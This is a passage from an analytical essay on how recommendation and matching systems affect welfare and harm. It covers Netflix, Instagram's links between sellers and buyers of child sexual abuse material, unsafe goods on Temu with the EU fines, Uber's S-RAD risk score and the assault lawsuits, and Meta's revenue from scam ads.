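The larger limitation is that the students valued whole platforms, so their answers don't isolate the effect of ranking. An app with a purely chronological feed could still be a trap if everyone's friends were on it. Ranking may deepen the trap by making the app harder to put down, or it may make the app more enjoyable for students who feel they have to use it. Researchers could separate these effects by offering students money to change their feed while keeping their account, then asking what they would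 pay for the whole campus to change feeds.

### Gains from personalized ranking

The evidence is more favourable to ranking when people are choosing films or furniture. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much Netflix's recommendations add to viewing. The researchers, who had all worked for Netflix as employees or contractors, used data on two million US users and about 7,000 films and series.

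The researchers built a statistical model of what people watch on Netflix, using differences in what the software had recommended to otherwise similar users. They then calculated what would happen under simpler systems, without switching users to them. Purely random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%, showing everyone the most popular titles by 12%, and the kind of personalization that Netflix used about ten years earlier by 4%. The popular list and the older system would also narrow the range of titles that people watch.

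To check the model, Netflix randomly raised or lowered how often users saw certain categories. The researchers then measured what people watched instead when a category became less prominent, and the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with those results.

The researchers tested whether people simply watch whatever Netflix recommends. They compared how likely a user is to watch a title recommended to them with how likely an average user is to watch it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference exists because Netflix recommends titles to people who were already more inclined to watch them. Another 42% exists because the recommendation has a stronger effect on those people than on others. Only 7% comes from the effect a recommendation would have on anyone.

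So the software is good at finding people who will respond, but Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about whether those people are better off. They expect that people who keep subscribing are getting something of value, but they can't tell from their model how a recommendation leads to more viewing. The viewing counts as engagement whether the recommendation saved a user ten minutes of searching for a film or tempted the user to lose an hour of sleep over an episode.

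A field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues at the online furniture shop Wayfair estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what it costs. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) reports that personalized rankings in the experiment produced substantial gains over showing every customer the bestsellers first, though some customers gained much more than others.

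I find this the strongest evidence in favour of ranking by predicted behaviour. Sofas are expensive and most people think before buying one, so a purchase is a much better sign of what someone wants than a reply to an irritating post. The estimate still infers value from choices, so it overstates the surplus if a customer regrets the sofa after a month.

### Why the measures disagree

A student could argue under an infuriating post, say in a survey that she doesn't want to see such posts, refuse $40 to give up the app, and gladly pay $20 for her whole campus to give it up. All four responses would be honest because each is about a different choice. A platform that records only the first, which is the least flattering, misses that she doesn't want to see such posts and would prefer that the whole campus give up the app.

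Clicks, replies and viewing time are useful because they cover every user and every item, and they reflect what people do when nobody is asking them questions. But the platform has to guess the reason for each one. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others would see. For example, many supporters of little-known authors promote those authors' books this way. A system that treats all such behaviour as personal taste will misjudge what some of its most active users like.

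Asking people what they want avoids having to infer it from their clicks. Economists have traditionally distrusted the answers because people lose nothing by answering inaccurately and may describe the reader they would like to be. Platforms also receive far fewer survey answers than clicks, which makes stated preferences harder to predict for each new post. And if seven weeks of X's ranked feed can change whom people follow and what they think of a war, it can presumably change which posts they say they want.

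Questions about money make people weigh the app against other things they could have. But the answers depend on income, since $59 means more to a poor student than to a rich one, and they depend heavily on what everyone else is assumed to do, as the TikTok figures show. Researchers also can't tell from a price for the whole app which part of it people would pay to keep.

Later regret comes closest to how people judge their own welfare, but it is the hardest to measure. Uğurel and Yabe define regret as the value of the best option a person had, minus the value of the one the system recommended. Suppose an app recommends a restaurant across town. The meal is worth $30 to the user beyond the bill, but the trip costs $22 in time and petrol, which leaves a gain of $8. A nearby café would have been worth $20 beyond the bill, and the trip would have cost $3, for a gain of $17. The regret is $17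 minus $8, or $9, even though the restaurant leaves the user better off than staying at home.

The user will never know this without having tried the café, and the app records only an accepted recommendation and perhaps a good review. Uğurel and Yabe used simulated travellers for this reason. A company could randomly withhold some recommendations from real users and ask them a few weeks later how satisfied they were with what they chose. Memory would distort some answers, and a sensible choice can still lead to a bad evening. The comparison would still detect disappointment that the original click could not show.

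Bursztyn and colleagues also count the harm to people who stay off an app and lose touch with friends, but none of these measures would include the harm to a stranger whom someone lies about in a popular post.

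## Investigations with test accounts and test purchases

People who trade in illegal goods are unlikely to describe it in a survey, and a platform may record each sale as a success in its data because both sides accepted it. Journalists, academics and regulators have therefore posed as users and customers to find out what platforms offer them.

A test account starts with no history. Researchers use it to take a few recorded steps, such as viewing one profile, and note what the platform recommends next. In a test purchase, they order goods like any other customer and send them to a laboratory.

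### Why an illegal market looks like any other shared interest

Software can find related accounts without any information about what they post or sell. One simple method compares their followers:

similarity = followers in common ÷ people who follow at least one of the two accounts

Suppose two orchid growers have 200 followers each and share 80 of them. Together they have 320 different followers, so their similarity is 80 ÷ 320 = 0.25. Even if all 200 of the first grower's followers also follow a film star with a million followers, the similarity between the grower and the star is only 0.0002. Someone who looks at the first grower's page will get a suggestion to follow the second grower, not the film star. The method favours small groups whose members follow the same few accounts, so it serves unusual interests well.

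Now suppose the two accounts sell something illegal. If their followers overlap to the same degree, the similarity is still 0.25, and the software suggests the second seller to anyone who looks at the first. Real systems use many more signals, but those based on behaviour also don't identify a trade as unlawful.

The "bought together" suggestions in online shops have this weakness too. If 500 of a million orders include one item and 400 include another, an average of 0.2 orders would include both by chance. If 60 orders include both, the pair occurs 300 times as often as expected by chance, so the shop has a good commercial reason to suggest the second item to anyone who buys the first. The calculation is the same for a teapot and a strainer as for two goods that are dangerous only when combined. A shop that checks products one at a time will miss the dangerous pair, because each item is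 legal to sell. It would have to check combinations, some of which also have lawful uses.

### The 2023 investigation of Instagram

In June 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Instagram was connecting buyers and sellers of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The newspaper worked with the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online services, and with Brian Levine, who directs the Rescue Lab at the University of Massachusetts.

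In the Stanford group's report, *Cross-Platform Dynamics of Self-Generated CSAM* (2023), Thiel found large networks of accounts openly advertising child sexual abuse material (CSAM) for sale. "Self-generated" means that the accounts appeared to belong to minors selling sexual images of themselves. The term can hide coercion, since adults force some minors to produce these images.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's letter to Meta later that month, *Report of Instagram's Algorithm Facilitating Pedophile Networks*, summarizes what happened to the test accounts. When researchers used one to view a single account that promoted CSAM, Instagram immediately suggested other accounts used by sellers and buyers. A system that groups accounts by shared contacts would produce this mixture because it doesn't need to distinguish buyers from sellers. The letter quotes the Stanford report as calling the recommendations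 "a key reason" why Instagram was effective for advertising CSAM.

Instagram's recommendations actively helped new buyers to find sellers. Twitter's were "more conservative", according to the same report, and suggested fewer accounts of this kind. But Twitter failed at the more basic task of removing material that it had the means to identify. Platforms can recognize known images by their hashes, which are short digital fingerprints computed from a file. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing the distribution of illicit sexual content by minors online* says researchers found matches for known CSAM on public Twitter profiles, where hash checks should have stopped it. Twitter fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

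Meta set up a task force in response and blocked some of the search terms involved. According to The Independent's *Meta scrambles to fix Instagram algorithm connecting 'vast paedophile network'*, Meta also said that it had taken down 27 such networks in the previous two years and had removed 490,000 accounts for breaking its child safety rules in January 2023 alone. This was considerable effort, but the figures don't measure how many sellers remained or how often Instagram had recommended the removed accounts beforehand. The senators believed that Meta was able to do more, because it had mapped and suppressed networks of users after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, but that it lacked the will.

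### A smaller test after Meta's changes

The Stanford Internet Observatory investigated again later in 2023 and reported the results in *An update on the SG-CSAM ecosystem*. Researchers started from accounts they found through search, checked whom those accounts followed, and repeated this for each new seller. They identified 162 likely sellers and 70 likely buyers on Instagram, and 81 likely sellers on Twitter.

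The researchers found fewer sellers than in the first report, but they gathered most of the new data in a week, while the first study took months. The comparison between platforms is also unreliable, because Twitter had withdrawn the data access that researchers used the first time and limited how many posts an account could view in a day.

Some of Meta's changes had taken effect. Instagram now blocked the search results completely, where it had once shown a warning that users could click past. But slightly altering a blocked term got round the block, and the researchers could still easily find accounts that led to the rest of the network.

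This second test traced who followed whom but did not record what Instagram recommended. It therefore shows that the market had survived, but not whether Instagram's recommendations were still bringing customers to the market. The Stanford group nevertheless repeated its advice that platforms change their recommendation systems.

### How often real users get the match

One recorded case from a test account is enough to prove that a system makes a certain match, and to refute any claim that its safeguards always work. It is weak evidence of how often the match reaches real users, because a new account has shown only one interest, and a single view may determine almost everything the platform recommends to it. An ordinary user who came across the same profile would have hundreds of other views and follows that also affect the recommendations.

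The researchers also knew to start at sellers' profiles. Suppose a platform has a billion users, and one in 100,000 of them, or 10,000 people, views a seller's profile in a given month. If half of those people get a suggestion to follow another seller, and a tenth of that half accept it, the system creates 500 new connections a month. Testers who start at a seller's profile would see such a suggestion half the time, although only one user in 200,000 sees it in a month. That rate would be negligible for most faults in a recommendation system, but 500 new connections a month would be appalling for this crime.

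These numbers are invented, and only the platform has the records to replace them with real ones. Outsiders mostly depend on regulators or lawsuits, such as those over harm to children, to obtain such records. Even complete records would leave some doubt about how much difference the suggestions make, because some buyers would have found the sellers anyway through search or links on other sites. A platform could normally measure this by switching the suggestions off for a random group of users, but here it would be hard to justify leaving them on for everyone else.

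Testers also can't be sure who runs an account. The Stanford group set up its systems so that researchers would neither see nor store the illegal images, which is why it counts "likely" sellers. In the second test, one Instagram user who claimed to be 14 had a profile on an adult website that had verified the person as at least 18. Offering to sell such material is a crime in the United States whatever the seller's real age, but fewer minors may be involved than there are accounts.

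### Test purchases on Temu

Test purchases can give a better idea of how common a problem is, because buyers can choose products at random. The Belgian consumer organization Testachats did this with Temu, a Chinese-owned marketplace that reported 115.7 million monthly users in the European Union in 2025. It bought 27 children's products, 27 USB chargers and 27 pieces of jewellery.

According to Euroconsumers' *Systemic failures in product compliance on TEMU and Shein* (2025), 26 of the 27 children's products and 26 of the 27 chargers broke at least one requirement. Some failures were only missing or faulty labels, but eight of the children's products had high-severity faults, such as parts that could choke a child, and five of the chargers had severe electrical faults. Euroconsumers counts no failures among the jewellery, but Temu's *Statement to Danish Consumer Council* (2025) mentions one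 necklace. The letter that Temu was answering gave otherwise identical totals. Temu said it had identified 53 products on its site that matched the descriptions.

If the 27 chargers were a fair sample, very likely more than 80% of Temu's charger listings would fail. The share of failing chargers among those sold could be quite different. For example, if one listing in ten is compliant and those listings get half of the sales, half of the chargers people buy are compliant. Temu's ranking affects which listings customers see, so it could make their risk of buying a failing charger much lower or higher than the share of failing listings, but the test purchases did not measure this.

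The European Commission, the EU's executive body, had an independent testing organization make test purchases for it. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives no exact figures, but states that a "very high percentage" of the chargers failed basic safety tests and that a high percentage of the baby toys posed risks of medium to high severity. An official said that some chargers overheated and caught fire, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU fines Temu €200 million over unsafe products* (2026). Data from customs and market inspectors also showed high failure rates in the categories tested.

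The fine of May 2026 was for an inadequate risk assessment, not for the sale of these goods. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission decided that Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. It also found that Temu had not properly assessed whether its recommendations and influencer promotions could spread such products further. The decision does not establish that Temu's software favoured unsafe chargers over safe ones, though the software might do so if the unsafe ones are cheaper and customers can't tell the difference.

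Temu called the fine "disproportionate" and said the decision "does not reflect the current state of our systems" (Chan, *Chinese online retailer Temu fined $232 million for unsafe toys and electronics*, 2026). Two Temu companies have appealed (Tar and Crofts, *Temu companies appealing €200m EU fine*, 2026).

On 26 October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan for correcting the breach. *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes the plan. Temu will examine whether its recommender systems increase the spread of illegal goods, which the test purchases did not settle, and how sellers use its features to promote those goods. It has four months to deliver an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November.

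Three weeks later the Commission issued a second set of preliminary findings, about what Temu does to reduce the risk. The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026) reports that Temu requires safety test reports for only a very small share of products and often doesn't check the ones it gets. Sellers who lose one store can keep trading through others. Temu can contest these findings before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

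### Why screening is difficult

A constraint can remove an illegal match only if the platform recognizes that the match is illegal. Hashes identify only images that somebody has already found and recorded, so they miss the new images that minors keep making of themselves to sell. Software that looks for nudity detects little in the public advertisements for this material, because they usually aren't explicit. The Stanford group concluded that platforms need human investigators to keep up with sellers' changing tactics.

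Unsafe goods are hard to recognize from their listings because a photo of a charger that catches fire can look exactly like a photo of one that doesn't, and a seller can write the same description for both. The Commission's preliminary view is that Temu's moderation focuses on the information in the listing and too little on the safety of the product.

Sellers also disguise what they list. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress, another large Chinese marketplace, €550 million under the same law. Sellers could avoid AliExpress's product checks by listing goods in a category with looser requirements, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures* reports that some illegal goods stayed on sale for several weeks even after AliExpress detected them. AliExpress said it would appeal, according to Oelofse's *AliExpress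 hit with record EU fine* (2026).

Testachats found that reports from the public are a weak substitute for screening. When its testers complained as ordinary customers, Temu and Shein sent standard replies and took no action. When the organization complained in its own name, Shein removed the reported products within days and Temu responded after several weeks. Neither removed other listings for similar products.

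Stricter screening catches more illegal sellers but also removes more lawful ones. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's million sellers trade illegally, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It flags 900 illegal sellers and 9,990 lawful ones. If the platform closed every flagged account, about eleven in twelve of the sellers it removed would be lawful. Human reviewers could tell the two groups apart, but the Commission found that AliExpress had too few staff for its checks, and has taken the preliminary view that Temu has not increased its moderators in line with its listings.

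Removing lawful sellers can also make illegal ones harder to find. Twitter allows adult content, and the Stanford researchers saw people who lawfully sell it there urging others to report accounts that claimed to sell CSAM. They found nothing similar on Instagram, which effectively bans adult content. The researchers suggest that such a ban may drive lawful and unlawful sellers into the same hidden networks, where nobody wants to attract attention. They caution that the two services differ too much to support a general rule.

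A platform could reduce the harm from mistakes by requiring less certainty to stop recommending an account than to close it. The same choice arises with suspected fraudsters. Under this rule, a seller flagged in error would keep the shop and its existing customers but find fewer new ones. The rule would have addressed the fault that the Instagram test accounts exposed, because suspected sellers would have had to find buyers without the software's recommendations.

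A broader rule can work without detecting anything illegal. In preliminary findings against TikTok, which datalawgy quotes in *DSA tracker #10*, the Commission says the service should stop recommending minors' videos to other users through its main feed. TikTok would need to know only the account holder's age, though that is difficult to verify. The rule would protect children whom no detector had flagged, but a 17-year-old musician would also lose the easiest way to find an audience.

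## Company records on how Uber pairs drivers and riders

A tester who orders a ride can see which driver Uber sends, but not which other drivers were available or how Uber chose among them. Thousands of passengers have sued Uber over sexual assault or harassment by drivers, and some of this information has come out through those lawsuits. According to the records, Uber scored its matches for risk of harm and then had to decide how to use the scores.

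### How the safety score works

*Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem* (Steel, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, drew on sealed court records and interviews with more than a dozen current and former employees. In 2016 Uber's data scientists reported that safety incidents were rare but predictable. Assaults typically happened late at night or at weekends, after a pickup near a bar. The victims were mostly women, and drunk passengers were especially vulnerable. Most offenders were men with low ratings and earlier complaints of sexual misconduct.

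By 2017 an Uber team was developing a machine-learning model with 43 predictors, including passengers' reports of a "creepy driver", earlier safety incidents and the number of bars near the pickup. The model became Safety Risk Assessed Dispatch, or S-RAD, which scores the risk of each possible pairing of a driver and a rider.

Uber tested S-RAD in Los Angeles in 2018 and found that it "correctly anticipated 15 percent of sexual assaults" on its basic ride service. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many trips S-RAD flagged. Flagging 15% of trips at random would also catch about 15% of assaults, but catching that many by flagging 1% of trips would be far better than chance. In a presentation a few months later, Uber staff called the tool potentially the "most effective intervention" against sexual assault. By 2022 Uber was using it across the United States.

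The score now seems to leave out some of the strongest warning signs. Courthouse News' *In sexual assault trial, Uber driver admits lack of consent* reports on a deposition by Sunny Wong, Uber's director of applied science. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects the place, the time and how often the driver seeks work at night and on weekends. Wong said it does not use the driver's gender or past complaints against the driver. Uber may handle complaints separately by closing accounts, but the 2017 model used them.

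When a rider requests a trip, Uber's software considers the safety score along with distance and the number of drivers and riders nearby. The score therefore works mainly as a penalty that a short enough pickup can outweigh. Suppose driver A is 3 minutes away with a safety score of 0.8, and driver B is 7 minutes away with a score of 0.4, where a higher score means more risk. The software picks the driver with the lowest total of waiting time plus the score multiplied by a weight. With a weight of 5, A's total is 7 and B's is 9, so A gets the trip. With a weight of 15, A's total is 15 and B's is 13, so B gets it. If A is the only driver nearby, A gets the trip whatever the weight.

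According to an internal document from 2024 quoted by Steel, the system "still dispatched trips identified as high-risk". Choosing the weight means deciding how much danger to accept in exchange for a faster pickup. In a 2021 brainstorming document on safety standards, Uber staff wrote that their goal was to "protect the company and set the tolerable risk level for our operations".

Uber could also use the score as a constraint, blocking a trip when the score exceeded a threshold that varied by city and time of day. The definitions in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 44* (2026) list "downranking, blocking, soft-filtering, hard-filtering" as possible responses to a score. How often Uber blocked a pairing is not public, so it is unclear whether the thresholds stopped many pairings or only a handful of extreme cases.

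### 400,181 reports and Uber's reply

From 2017 to 2022, passengers, drivers and others reported sexual assault or misconduct on 400,181 Uber trips in the United States, according to court records Steel obtained. Uber had published 12,522 reports for those years, because its safety reports covered only five of the 21 categories it tracked. The unpublished categories included masturbation and threats of sexual violence.

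Uber replied the same day. In *Uber's record on safety is clear*, Nilles (2025), the company's head of safety for the Americas, wrote that most of the 400,000 reports were unaudited and could include false claims by people seeking refunds. Reports of any kind came from about 0.006% of the 6.3 billion US trips in the period. Nilles put the rate for the most serious reports at 1 in 5 million trips.

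Nilles also told the *Times* that about 75% of the reports were "less serious", such as flirting or comments on someone's appearance. That leaves about 100,000 more serious reports, eight times as many as Uber published. Some of those may be false or in the wrong category, but Uber employees acknowledged that victims probably underreport, out of shame or because many drivers learn where they live.

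The rate of 1 in 5 million implies about 1,260 reports over the six years, only about a tenth of the 12,522 that Uber classed as serious enough to publish. The rate for all five published categories is about 1 in 500,000.

Nilles credits S-RAD with helping to cut the rate of assault and misconduct reports by 10% since its launch, as part of an overall fall of 44% between 2017 and 2022. The 44% covers only serious sexual assault, so the 10% can't simply be counted as part of it. Most of the larger fall must also have other causes. A 10% cut would still be valuable, since at the average for those six years of about 67,000 reports a year, it would mean nearly 7,000 fewer.

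The court order defines a "holdout group" of trips on which Uber took no action based on the score. If Uber chose those trips at random, comparing them with the rest would show how many reports the tool prevented. Nilles does not say whether the 10% comes from such a comparison.

### The risk on a flagged trip

Nilles argues that S-RAD can reduce incidents overall but "cannot reliably predict whether an individual pairing or trip will result in an incident". The arithmetic supports this, even if the tool predicts much better than chance.

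Suppose that the 1% of trips flagged as riskiest account for 15% of incidents. The 15% comes from the Los Angeles test, while the 1% is an assumption. On these figures, a flagged trip is 15 times as likely to have an incident as the average trip. If incidents happen on 1 trip in 5 million overall, they happen on about 1 in 333,000 flagged trips. The table repeats the calculation for the broader counts of reports, assuming for simplicity that flagged trips account for 15% of those too.

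| Reports counted, 2017–2022 | Number | Average trip | Flagged trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's "most serious" reports | about 1,260 | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 333,000 |
| The five published categories | 12,522 | 1 in 503,000 | 1 in 33,500 |
| All sexual assault and misconduct | 400,181 | 1 in 15,700 | 1 in 1,050 |

Even by the broadest count, more than 99.9% of flagged trips would end without a report. If Uber had to flag 5% of trips to catch the same 15% of incidents, a flagged trip would be only three times as dangerous as the average trip.

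The flag can still be useful even though the risk per trip is low. Uber's US trips averaged about 1.05 billion a year in this period, so flagging 1% of them would cover 10.5 million trips. Based on the middle row of the table, about 310 reports of serious sexual assault a year would come from those trips. Whether Uber should act on the flag depends on how much the action would burden riders on the rest of the flagged trips.

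### Refusing, re-pairing, warning or recording

Refusing a trip has the most serious drawbacks. If Uber refused every flagged trip, it would turn away about 33,500 riders for each serious assault report it avoided. Many of them would be drunk and outside a bar at night. If more than one in 33,500 then came to similar harm while driving or walking home, the policy would do more harm than it prevented. Nilles makes this argument against blocking "all requests from bars late at night", and it is persuasive against a rule that broad.

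A lawyer for one plaintiff, Jaylynn Dean, suggested during Wong's deposition that Uber could prevent half of all reported sexual assaults by blocking the 10% of trips with the highest scores. If half of the assaults occur on those trips, those trips are five times as dangerous as the average trip. Uber would have to block about 105 million trips a year, or roughly 100,000 for each report in the five published categories.

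But Uber can block a pairing without refusing the trip if it has another driver to send. Suppose finding a safer driver for every flagged trip adds two minutes to the wait and halves the risk. Each year, riders would wait an extra 350,000 hours in total, and there would be about 157 fewer reports of serious assault. That is around 2,200 hours per report avoided, or two minutes each for some 67,000 riders. Few riders would object to that, and Nilles's point about stranded passengers doesn't apply.

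How much it helps to pair a rider with a different driver depends on where the risk comes from. If a trip has a high risk score mostly because the rider is leaving a bar at 2 a.m., the score will be high with any nearby driver. The driver Uber passes over will also pick up someone else, so the total risk falls only if that driver is less dangerous to the next passenger, perhaps a sober one at midday, or if Uber gives the driver less work.

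For drivers with a history of complaints, a constraint on the driver may work better than a penalty on the pairing. Uber already excludes drivers with any report of sexual misconduct from its service for teenagers, according to a letter from the Office of Debbie Dingell (2026), a member of Congress. Her office asks why the rule does not cover all riders. But innocent drivers would lose work if people made false complaints to get a free ride. Complaints may also reflect passengers' prejudice, much as cancellations reflected drivers' prejudice in the Boston ride experiment. Uber could require two independent complaints before excluding a driver, or have staff investigate the first. According to the letter, staff typically don't investigate a first complaint if Uber considers it less serious.

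Warnings have a different weakness, which is that riders would soon ignore one that proved unnecessary more than 33,000 times for every serious assault. Uber did not show riders their scores, and Wong testified that doing so would not be practical. Uber could have given general advice about the riskiest hours and places without using scores, but it left those patterns out of its safety reports. According to one internal presentation, publishing them could have "serious business implications", including fewer users at peak times. Nilles says Uber did not want to push people into driving drunk. Both concerns may have influenced the decision.

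Uber can record trips without predicting which ones are dangerous. The company found that the possibility of recording deterred misconduct even when the camera was off, and a 2017 presentation concluded that default recording with cheap cameras was feasible and cost-effective. Steel reports that Uber decided against mandatory cameras largely because requiring them could make drivers look like employees, who cost more than independent contractors. Nilles says practical problems and privacy mattered just as much. Drivers can choose to record video, and both drivers and riders can record audio, but a driver who plans an assault will presumably leave the camera off.

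Uber can also act on what happens during a ride. In December 2023, a trip in Houston that should have taken 22 minutes lasted about five hours, with a long stop near a motel. Uber's software sent the passenger two notifications and an automated call, and she answered none of them. She later reported that the driver had raped her. A long unexplained stop and three unanswered messages are much stronger evidence of danger than anything Uber could have known before the pickup, and would justify a more forceful response, such as a staff member calling the driver.

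### What the juries decided

More than 3,300 similar federal cases were pending in April 2026, according to Reuters' *Uber faces second driver sexual assault trial following $8.5 million verdict* (2026). The court tries a few first, as "bellwethers", to help both sides estimate what the others are worth.

Dean's case was the first federal bellwether. In November 2023, when she was 19, she took an Uber to her hotel in Tempe, Arizona, after drinking. The driver ended the trip early in the app and, she said, raped her in the back of the car. Uber argued that she had consented, but the driver acknowledged in a deposition that she could not have consented.

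S-RAD had given the pairing a score of 0.81, which was above the late-night average for the Phoenix area. Auto Connected Car's *Federal Jury Finds Uber Liable For Sexual Assault In Bellwether Litigation Verdict* (2026) took this to mean "a high probability of a serious safety incident". Wong testified that the score is useful only for comparing the risk of pairings and would be misleading as a probability. The base rates support this. If just one US trip in a thousand scored 0.81, reading the score as the probability of an assault would imply about 850,000 assaults a year on those trips alone, over twelve times the yearly average for reports of every kind.

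In February 2026 the jury ordered Uber to pay Dean $8.5 million under a theory called apparent agency, which made Uber responsible for the driver's actions because she could reasonably believe that he worked for Uber. The jury rejected her claims of negligence and defective design and awarded no punitive damages. A juror told Courthouse News, in *Uber liable for sexual assault by driver*, that the jurors saw no obvious red flags in Uber's hiring of the driver, "so we felt that Uber wasn't negligent". This explanation does not mention the safety score.

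The design claim did not cover the matching software either. In *Pretrial Order No. 28* (2025), Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already dismissed the plaintiffs' argument that Uber's failure to block high-risk pairings was a product defect. He compared the matching algorithm to a taxi dispatcher, who performs a service. Plaintiffs can still argue that Uber provides the service carelessly, but they must prove carelessness, which they would not have to do under strict liability for a defective product.

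The other trials provide even less evidence about S-RAD. In September 2025, a California state jury considered an assault on a ride in 2016, before the Los Angeles test. The jury found that Uber had been negligent about safety but was not liable, because the negligence was not a substantial factor in the woman's harm, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Found Not Liable in First US Trial Over Driver Sexual Assault* (2025).

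The second federal trial, in North Carolina in April 2026, concerned a driver who grabbed a passenger's thigh in 2019. The jury found that he committed battery and awarded her $5,000 for emotional distress, according to Law360's *Uber's Latest Bellwether Loss Could Portend Trouble For Co* (2026). Uber had chosen this case for trial, and a Stanford law professor told The New York Times that it was "supposed to be one of Uber's stronger cases" (*Second Jury Finds Uber Responsible for Sexual Assault by a Driver*, 2026). Uber's lead lawyer argued that the verdicts had dampened "unrealistic expectations" of large settlements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber Unfazed by Sexual Assault Trial Verdicts* (2026).

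Uber said it would appeal both federal verdicts. In the Arizona case, it objects to the judge's instructions on apparent agency. If an appeals court agreed, Dean could lose the only claim she won. Law360's *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial* reports that Uber settled with a Texas woman in early October 2026, just before opening statements in the third scheduled federal bellwether trial. The settlement removed another chance for a jury to hear how the company pairs drivers and riders.

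### Gaps in the court records

Lawyers and journalists chose the documents the public has seen, and neither group had a reason to choose a representative sample. The plaintiffs' lawyers look for evidence that Uber knew of a danger and did too little, while Uber releases figures that make the service look safe. Readers can't tell from a quotation such as "still dispatched trips identified as high-risk" whether it came from an engineer proposing an improvement or a manager describing a policy.

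Uber and the plaintiffs each selected ten of the bellwether cases, so the cases are not a random sample. Uber is trying to recover 42 documents that it handed over by mistake. A federal appeals judge doubted that request at a hearing, according to Law360's *'Lessons Learned': 9th Circ. Judge Doubts Uber Clawback Bid*.

In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Uber to disclose the safety score for each trip in every newly filed case, and in 200 existing cases that the plaintiffs select. Uber must also list the other drivers who were available, with their scores, waiting times and actual or inferred gender. In principle, this data would show whether Uber passed over a safer driver to save a few minutes, but Uber may not have kept all of it. Breyer had questioned the company about this in April, according to the court's *Stipulation re Extension of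 Time to File Response re S-RAD Preservation* (2026).

Even complete disclosures of this kind would cover only trips that led to a lawsuit. If 60% of both these trips and ordinary late-night trips scored above 0.8, S-RAD could not help Uber identify which late-night trips were dangerous, but it would look like an excellent predictor to anyone who saw only the lawsuit trips. Researchers would need scores for a random sample of trips without incidents, which the order does not require Uber to produce.

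### Matching women with women

S-RAD leaves out the driver's gender, although according to Uber's internal documents, men are the offenders in the vast majority of cases. Uber addressed gender through a separate option that lets women drivers and riders choose each other. It introduced this in Saudi Arabia in 2019, at first for women drivers, and found that pairing women made rides much safer for both driver and passenger.

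Uber held the option back in the United States for years. According to Steel, internal messages showed concern about political reactions and lawsuits for sex discrimination and other claims, which Uber estimated could cost more than $100 million. Executives approved a US pilot for November 2024, then postponed it days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. An internal document read, "This is not the right environment to launch." In July 2025 Uber announced tests in Los Angeles, San Francisco and Detroit. Nilles said the company had needed time to work through the legal and cultural questions and make the service reliable.

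The discrimination concern is reasonable, because letting riders ask for women drivers can reduce men's work. Suppose 80 men and 20 women are driving, and 60 riders each want one trip. If Uber ignores gender, men get 48 of the trips on average. If 20 riders ask for a woman and each of the 20 women takes one of them, men get the other 40 trips, a sixth fewer. Nearly all of these men have never harmed a passenger, and they lose work because of what other men have done. When there are more riders than drivers, men lose no work, because every driver has a passenger.

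The case for the option is that it protects women from a serious physical danger and leaves the decision with them. It may also lead more women to drive, since safety was one of the main reasons women gave Uber for not driving or for avoiding certain hours. An automatic rule that sent women drivers to all women passengers would be harder to defend, because it would take more trips away from men and override the wishes of women who just want the nearest car.

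Uber could face lawsuits from men if it let riders request a driver of the same gender, and from women if it did not. In the same 2025 order that dismissed the claims about risky pairings, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed plaintiffs to argue that the app was defective because it lacked this option. Judge Breyer reasoned that the option is a feature of the app, like parental controls, whereas S-RAD is part of the ride service.

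## Company records on fraudulent advertising at Meta

When Uber's software rates a pairing as risky, Uber has to weigh a possible assault against a longer wait. Meta makes a similar decision when its software suspects an advertiser of fraud, but the advertiser is also a paying customer. In November 2025, Reuters began reporting on internal documents that show how Meta handled this conflict. The documents date from 2021 to 2025 and come from Meta's finance, lobbying, engineering and safety divisions.

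### What Meta estimated

According to Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads*, Meta projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. That figure includes ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products. A narrower category, "higher risk" scam ads, consists of those that show clear signs of fraud. By one estimate, Meta's services showed about 15 billion of these a day, roughly four for each daily user, and earned about $7 billion a year from them.

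Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the 10% projection "rough and overly-inclusive". He said the true figure was lower because the estimate had counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a new one. His objection is plausible because the category is so broad, but it does not address the $7 billion, which alone is more than 4% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

Another document estimated that Meta's platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States. This is weaker evidence about advertising, because some of that involvement may be fraudsters using WhatsApp to talk to people they found elsewhere (Uren, 2025, *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*).

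### Why one click brings more scams

According to the documents, users who click on a scam ad are likely to see more scam ads because Meta personalizes ads. The auction formula produces this effect by multiplying an advertiser's bid by the predicted chance that a particular user will respond. The same kind of prediction skewed the audiences for job ads.

Suppose a fake investment scheme bids $5 per click, and its strongest honest rival has a total value of 0.10. If Meta estimates that a user has a 1% chance of clicking, the scheme's total value is 0.05, ignoring quality scores, so it loses. If the user then clicks on a similar scam ad and the estimate rises to 3%, the scheme's total value is 0.15 and it wins. People who respond to scams therefore become easier for other fraudsters to reach, even if nobody at Meta intended it.

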